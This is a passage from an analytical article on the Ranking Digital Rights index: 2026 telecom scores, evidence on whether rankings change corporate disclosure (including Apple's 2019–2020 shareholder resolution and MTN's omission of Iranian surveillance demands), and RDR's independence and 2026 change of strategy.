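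X still scored well on several topics, coming second to ByteDance on freedom of expression and first on both how companies handle user data and the controls they give users. These scores are for written policies, and they show how far ahead of its rivals' policies Twitter's had been.

### Telecom companies in 2026

Telefónica led the June 2026 edition with 57 points, followed by MTN with 42 and América Móvil with 41. Ooredoo was last with 14, up from 9. The average score rose from 29 in 2022 to 34, and nine of the 12 companies improved. Orange gained the most, at nearly nine points. The three that declined, Telefónica, Vodafone and AT&T, had been the top three in 2022. Eight companies finished between 36 and 42, so a small drop in score could lower a company's rank by several places. Vodafone fell from second to fifth after losing two points, according to Ranking Digital Rights' *Vodafone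 Group Plc*.

Most of the measurable progress was in governance. For the first time, all 12 companies disclosed that they carry out some kind of human rights or risk assessment, according to Ranking Digital Rights. The governance score of e& (formerly Etisalat) rose by more than 20 points, and Axiata, Bharti Airtel and Ooredoo also made double-digit gains. Axiata scored zero on the whole Commitment category in 2015. In 2026 it scored 72 on the governance and management oversight indicator, according to Ranking Digital Rights' *G2. Governance and management oversight*.

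Operators told customers much less about what they do to their service than about their governance. MTN scored 67 on governance but 35 on freedom of expression, América Móvil 64 and 22, and Deutsche Telekom 54 and 16, according to the World Benchmarking Alliance.

Network shutdowns are the most serious case, because only an operator can carry out many of these orders. Access Now, a digital rights organisation, and its partners recorded 313 shutdowns in 52 countries in 2025, the most in any year so far. All 12 companies acknowledged that governments might order them to cut off service, and two thirds described how they handle such orders. But only MTN, Telefónica and Telenor disclosed how many they had received (Ndiwalana, *Telcos hang up on multistakeholder accountability to facilitate government demands*), and only MTN promised to notify affected users. Ranking Digital Rights judged the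 companies less transparent about shutdowns and censorship demands than they had been four years earlier (*2026 RDR Index reveals uneven progress and persistent transparency gaps*, 2026).

Companies were more willing to explain their procedures for handling government demands than to publish data on those demands. América Móvil had the best disclosure of its procedures but gave no figure for censorship requests. Ranking Digital Rights found that only AT&T, MTN and Telefónica published some data on orders to block websites or accounts. Ndiwalana, who considered data on demands to restrict content, also includes Telenor. No company reported censorship demands that officials made through informal channels.

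MTN's second place deserves particular caution. Ndiwalana points out that MTN consistently leaves out surveillance demands to its Iranian subsidiary, in which it has a 49 percent stake. MTN argues that, as a minority shareholder, it cannot influence the subsidiary's management. MTN's first transparency report showed that by far the most government demands for user data came from Iran, but the company later replaced it with a version that omitted those figures. MTN still received a near-perfect score for explaining how it handles such demands.

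None of the 12 companies published figures on the content or accounts they had restricted under their own rules. RDR had found the same gap at all 16 companies in 2015. AT&T did report blocking more than two billion spam calls a month, but it published that figure after the cut-off date.

Every company except Ooredoo now offered some way to opt out of personalised advertisements, and four of them explained this option for the first time. But only four had a formal policy on ad targeting, and only Telefónica said it assessed how targeting affects users' rights. Operators can also infer new facts about customers from their calls, movements and app use, but none of the 12 disclosed whether customers could stop this.

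Ucciferri's *Signal vs. noise* puts the companies' average score on algorithms at 15. Six committed themselves to human rights in their use of AI, and four more had published broader ethical principles. Only Deutsche Telekom, Telefónica and Telenor explained in any detail how they develop or govern these systems. Bharti Airtel was the only operator to state clearly that it uses customers' data to train algorithms, and the only one that RDR's summary lists as having no AI principles. None of the 12 said whether customers could refuse, and Ucciferri found no progress on that point since 2022.

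## Whether ranking changes what companies do

The RDR Index has led some companies to publish more, and several have acknowledged its influence. It is much harder to show that the ranking caused the general rise in scores, or that companies treat their users better because of it.

RDR expects a ranking to work partly through reputation, with low scores bringing bad press and high scores bringing praise. The published criteria then show a company what to do next. In *Our Theory of Change*, RDR also counts on other people to use the results. Investors can cite them when questioning managers, campaigners when writing to companies, and lawmakers when drafting rules. Researchers can apply the method to firms that RDR does not cover. In 2015, Maréchal described another route, in which customers would choose services by their scores and companies would compete for those customers. That route has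 the least evidence behind it. *Our Impact*, RDR's collection of the project's achievements, gives no example of customers leaving a company over its score.

### Changes that companies made

In the summer of 2018 an independent evaluator interviewed 12 company representatives, and eight confirmed that their companies had made changes to better fit RDR's indicators. MacKinnon also recalls that some companies opposed a public ranking in 2013 and later used its methodology internally, but the interviews are stronger evidence because someone outside RDR conducted them. Still, RDR's summary omits the companies' names and the size of the changes, and people who agree to an interview about a ranking probably think better of it than those who decline.

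Some changes match RDR's criticisms so closely that coincidence is unlikely. Facebook lost points in 2015 because its report on government requests did not make clear which services it covered. After RDR finalised its data, Facebook updated the report to specify that it included Messenger, Instagram and WhatsApp, according to New America's *Ranking—and Improving—Digital Rights*. Telefónica carried out all three recommendations RDR made to it in 2019. In its first transparency report, MTN cited RDR as a source of the reporting standards it had followed.

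Companies also began publishing figures on content removal, which matters more to users, but RDR's part in this is less certain. In 2015 no ranked company published data on how it enforced its own rules. Twitter released some in February 2016, and by 2018 several other companies had done the same. In an interview with DW Akademie (2018), MacKinnon said that 17 of the 22 ranked companies had made changes in the past year, many of them in "direct response" to the previous evaluation. But she gave the enforcement figures as an example of an indirect effect.

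Rivalry between companies may have helped. In *Competition, Collaboration, and Corporate Accountability Rankings*, Sullivan (2015) drew on his own work ranking electronics companies on their use of conflict minerals from the Democratic Republic of Congo. One senior executive complained that the method was "too focused on areas that do not result in real action". Sullivan recalls that nearly every company scored badly, but that their relative positions "fired up the competitive instincts", and a second ranking in 2012 found major progress. He also predicted that other companies would not be content to let Google keep the top score in the RDR Index. Microsoft did overtake Google in 2019, but both companies' scores have barely changed since 2020, so any competition between them seems to have stopped.

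On 23 June 2026 MTN announced that it had risen from sixth to second, and its sustainability chief, Nompilo Morafo, credited "deliberate steps" on governance and transparency. This publicity suggests that the company values its rank, though not that it changed its policies to get it. RDR had compared MTN only with other telecom companies, and only on what it disclosed. Ajao (2026), in *MTN ranks second worldwide on digital rights index*, reported that MTN had been named second-best in the world "for protecting digital rights", but did point out how low its score was.

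### The Apple resolution

The best documented case involves investors. In 2017 Apple scored 35 points and ranked seventh of 12 internet and mobile companies. 9to5Mac reported that a major reason was how little Apple disclosed about freedom of expression. Apple ranked seventh again in 2019.

On 9 September 2019 Lisa Lindsley of SumOfUs, a campaign group, submitted a resolution to Apple on behalf of 13 shareholders. It asked the board for an annual report on Apple's policies on freedom of expression, including whether the company had publicly committed to respect freedom of expression as a human right. The supporting statement cited Apple's place in the 2019 Index and RDR's criticism that it had made no such commitment. The shareholders wanted the report "to close those gaps", according to correspondence Lindsley sent to the US Securities and Exchange Commission (*Request by Apple Inc. to omit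 proposal submitted by Lisa Lindsley*, 2019).

Apple tried to keep the resolution off the ballot. Under the Commission's rules, a company could exclude a proposal if shareholders had voted on two others about substantially the same subject in the past five years and the more recent had won less than 6 percent of the vote. Apple pointed to proposals that had won 1.8 percent in 2016 and 5.6 percent in 2018. Lindsley replied that the 2016 proposal was about doing business in high-risk countries and covered terrorism and climate change as well as human rights.

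The resolution failed on 26 February 2020, with 40.6 percent in favour and 59.4 percent against, NDTV reported. But experts thought that was enough support to push Apple to respond, according to the South China Morning Post's *Apple vote sounds ‘warning’ over China app takedowns* (2020). On 4 September, the day before the deadline for shareholders to submit resolutions for the 2021 meeting, Apple published a human rights policy that its board had approved (McGregor, *Apple introduces new human rights policy after criticism of censorship in China*, 2020).

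MacKinnon told Ranking Digital Rights that seeing Apple respond to a resolution citing RDR's data was one of her proudest moments. The order of events supports her, since RDR identified a missing commitment, shareholders asked for it, and Apple then adopted a policy on the subject. RDR helped define the demand, but much of the pressure on Apple came from others. Institutional Shareholder Services and Glass Lewis, two firms that advise large investors on how to vote, backed the resolution, and 130,000 people signed a petition, according to SumOfUs (2020). The digital rights group Access Now (2020) had also written to Apple about its RDR results and its censorship of apps. Apple replied two weeks before the vote that it had always considered freedom of expression a fundamental human right. It had also drawn criticism for removing apps that let people in China get round censorship, and an app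 that Hong Kong protesters used to avoid the police.

The policy was limited. Where national law conflicts with human rights standards, Apple promised to obey the law "while seeking to respect" human rights principles. McGregor found no mention of oversight or of how Apple would track its progress. According to ICCR's *Freedom of Expression / Curbs on VPNs*, investors responded with another resolution that again cited RDR and asked how Apple was putting the policy into practice. A November letter from SumOfUs to the Commission shows that Apple asked to exclude that resolution too.

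The new policy probably helped Apple's score, which fell much less than those of Microsoft, Google and Facebook when RDR made its criteria harder in 2020. It has hardly changed since then.

### Campaigners, lawmakers and researchers

Access Now has repeatedly written to the ranked companies asking for specific improvements. Twelve of the 16 companies replied after the first Index, according to Ranking Digital Rights' *Companies Respond to RDR’s 2015 Corporate Accountability Index* (2016). Kakao promised to give freedom of expression the same institutional commitment as privacy. AT&T, which had assessed none of its American operations for their effect on human rights, said it was assessing its newly acquired Mexican wireless business.

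Yahoo's response was friendly but not specific. Its lawyer Nicole Karlebach wrote for the LSE Media Policy Project (2015) that the company welcomed the chance for dialogue and was studying the findings. When Access Now wrote the following year, Yahoo was still "actively studying, analyzing and considering" them.

Fewer companies now reply to the letters. Ranking Digital Rights reported that more than half of the 22 companies replied after the 2018 edition. The Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Stepping up to the challenge* counted ten of 24 after the 2019 edition. By 20 October 2025, Access Now had heard from only two of the 14 platforms in that year's ranking, Meta and Microsoft. The organisations made these counts at different intervals after the letters went out, but timing alone is unlikely to explain so large a fall. Meta objected mildly that its encrypted services present different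 challenges from its public platforms. Companies seem more inclined to ignore a poor score than to dispute it in public, though some that ignore Access Now may still be talking to Ranking Digital Rights in private.

RDR's influence on legislation is harder to trace. The clearest example is a bill introduced in the New York City Council in September 2018, which would have stopped cable companies from refusing service to customers who did not agree to have their personal information collected. The bill drew partly on a study by the New School's Digital Equity Lab, which had used RDR's method to compare the city's internet providers. An official in the mayor's technology office said the study had provided "evidence and encouragement" for the bill.

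MacKinnon also thinks there "could have been some RDR influence" on the European Union's Digital Services Act, which requires large platforms to assess risks, publish transparency reports and handle complaints. These requirements resemble RDR's criteria, but the resemblance is weak evidence of influence. European lawmakers could have taken the ideas of risk assessment and complaint handling from the UN Guiding Principles, which set them out as responsibilities of companies before RDR existed.

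RDR publishes its method under a licence that lets anyone adapt it, and by 2026 researchers and activists in more than 40 countries had done so. The Digital Rights Foundation applied it to the privacy policies of telecom companies in Pakistan, and SMEX to mobile operators in the Arab region, according to encore (2018). MacKinnon says the SMEX study showed how little those operators disclosed and how poor their policies were. It also helped counter the suspicion that digital rights are a Western concern, since people in the region had chosen to hold their own companies to the same criteria. SMEX and Internet Sans Frontières have discussed results with companies, but RDR does not describe what the companies changed afterwards.

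### Simplification and independence

In 2001, before RDR existed, the human rights lawyer Maria Green reviewed the use of human rights indicators. As Maréchal recounts, she reported two common complaints about indices that combine many judgements into one score: they tend to reflect their compilers' concerns, and they simplify so much that some critics consider the results nearly meaningless. Green added that an index with an opaque method invites accusations of bias.

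RDR publishes its criteria and evidence, which is a good answer to the charge of opacity. Maréchal also argues that the criteria put the UN Guiding Principles into practice. But the principles do not specify how to weigh a promise about algorithms against a figure on network shutdowns. Somebody has to decide, and ByteDance's rank in 2025 depended heavily on that choice. Ndiwalana, who works for RDR, accepts that transparency scores "can be misleading when decontextualized".

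If RDR published only the detailed answers, which are more informative than the total score, it would lose the ranking and with it much of the press coverage and the rivalry that Sullivan thought effective. A reasonable compromise is to use the total to attract attention and the individual indicators to decide what to ask for, as Access Now does in its letters.

When Google came first in 2015, The Register (2015) made a more pointed accusation. It noted that Eric Schmidt chaired both New America, RDR's host, and Alphabet, Google's parent company, and called the arrangement "policy laundering", meaning the use of a third party to make a company's preferred policies look legitimate. RDR took no money from the companies it ranked, but New America had received millions of dollars from Google and Schmidt. Concern about their influence grew in 2017, when New America dismissed Barry Lynn, a critic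 of monopolies, after his views had reportedly displeased its big donors. New America disputed that explanation (Hackett, 2017, *Google-Funded Think Tank Disputes Why It Booted Antitrust Crusader*).

RDR's later decisions count against the suspicion, although it was reasonable. While still at New America, RDR added criteria on targeted advertising and algorithms, which are central to Google's business, and Google's score fell sharply.

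### Better policies and better behaviour

A company can raise its score by improving a document, but this may do little to protect people. In 2026 the Norwegian operator Telenor admitted that it had given Myanmar's military government call logs and location data on suspected political opponents after the 2021 coup. Activists say this led to arrests and executions. Telenor was a GNI member and is one of the few operators RDR credits with committing to resist inappropriate government demands. Ndiwalana attributes the admission to legal action in Norway.

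RDR expects companies to keep their published promises for fear that researchers will expose them if they don't. This works only if someone has the access and the money to check. Some of the changes companies reported affected users directly, such as Facebook's decision to encrypt all WhatsApp messages and calls by default. Facebook mentioned that decision in its 2016 reply to Access Now but did not credit the ranking for it.

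### Other causes

Scores may also rise for reasons unrelated to RDR. Maréchal warned in 2015 that the effects of a ranking would be hard to quantify and its causal role hard to establish. Comparing the 2022 and 2025 scores, RDR attributes the progress of Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent largely to a three-year regulatory crackdown in China and to pressure from international investors. *The 2026 RDR Index* (2026) suggests that an EU directive on corporate reporting may explain the gains of telecom companies in Africa, Asia and Latin America. The directive covers board oversight and risk management, and those companies improved most on governance. MacKinnon had expected a similar effect in 2018 from the EU's data protection law.

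ByteDance provides a rough test of whether a company needs to be ranked repeatedly to score well. RDR first ranked it in 2025, and it finished just behind Apple and Kakao, which had been in the Index for years. A company can evidently reach that level without earlier public scores. But this is only one case, and ByteDance could have read the criteria at any time. A better test would compare many ranked companies with similar unranked ones over several years.

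The evidence that ranking changes what companies do is strongest for small changes that match a particular RDR criticism, especially when the company acknowledges the connection. It is much weaker for higher average scores, because laws and investors can also raise them.

### Gains without outside scrutiny

X showed how quickly a company can withdraw voluntary disclosures. Global Voices' *A decade of digital rights* reports that X's fall in the ranking coincided with its move into private ownership and the elimination of its human rights team. Private ownership also meant that outside shareholders could no longer put a resolution to an annual meeting, a method that had worked at Apple. RDR recorded the damage in detail but could not prevent it. Laws offer firmer protection, but they can also be weakened, as when the EU loosened its reporting directive in early 2026.

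Another problem is that a telecom company can climb the ranking while accepting less outside oversight. In 2018 the Global Network Initiative's *2018 Corporate Accountability Index Highlights Good Practices by GNI Companies* highlighted that its members held three of the top four telecom places. In 2026 none of the top three was a member. Telefónica had left in 2022, MTN in 2024 and Vodafone in 2025. Of the 12 ranked operators, only Orange and Telenor were still members.

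A company that leaves the GNI gives up its independent assessments and its confidential exchanges with civil society groups. Vodafone promised to keep following the GNI's principles, but outsiders are now less able to check whether it does. MTN's case is more troubling because it rose to second place after leaving, while it continued to omit surveillance demands in Iran. There is no evidence that the ranking encouraged either company to leave. But a high score could make it easier for a company to dismiss concerns about its departure, and readers who see only the score will not know that the company has left.

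### RDR's change of strategy in 2026

RDR had begun to question its own approach before it published those results. When it announced its independence in April 2026, it wrote that every organisation has a duty to confront its "operating dogmas", and asked who gains from its work. It had concluded that the largest technology companies would not close some of the most serious gaps soon.

RDR now plans short "flash investigations" with partner organisations on subjects beyond privacy and freedom of expression. It also wants to support smaller platforms, regional projects and Indigenous data initiatives that could give people an alternative to the dominant companies. It says it will pay its partners properly and prioritise small, underfunded groups. Experts at the International Corporate Accountability Roundtable, a coalition that works on corporate abuses, already help lead RDR's main research.

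RDR will still talk to companies, on the understanding that its role is to advance accountability and "not facilitate transparency washing". Transparency washing means publishing information to look accountable without becoming accountable. RDR has kept its index, and an index that rewards disclosure is especially vulnerable to this. The new investigations could reduce the risk if they examine what companies do as well as what they publish, but the April announcement does not explain how RDR will carry them out.
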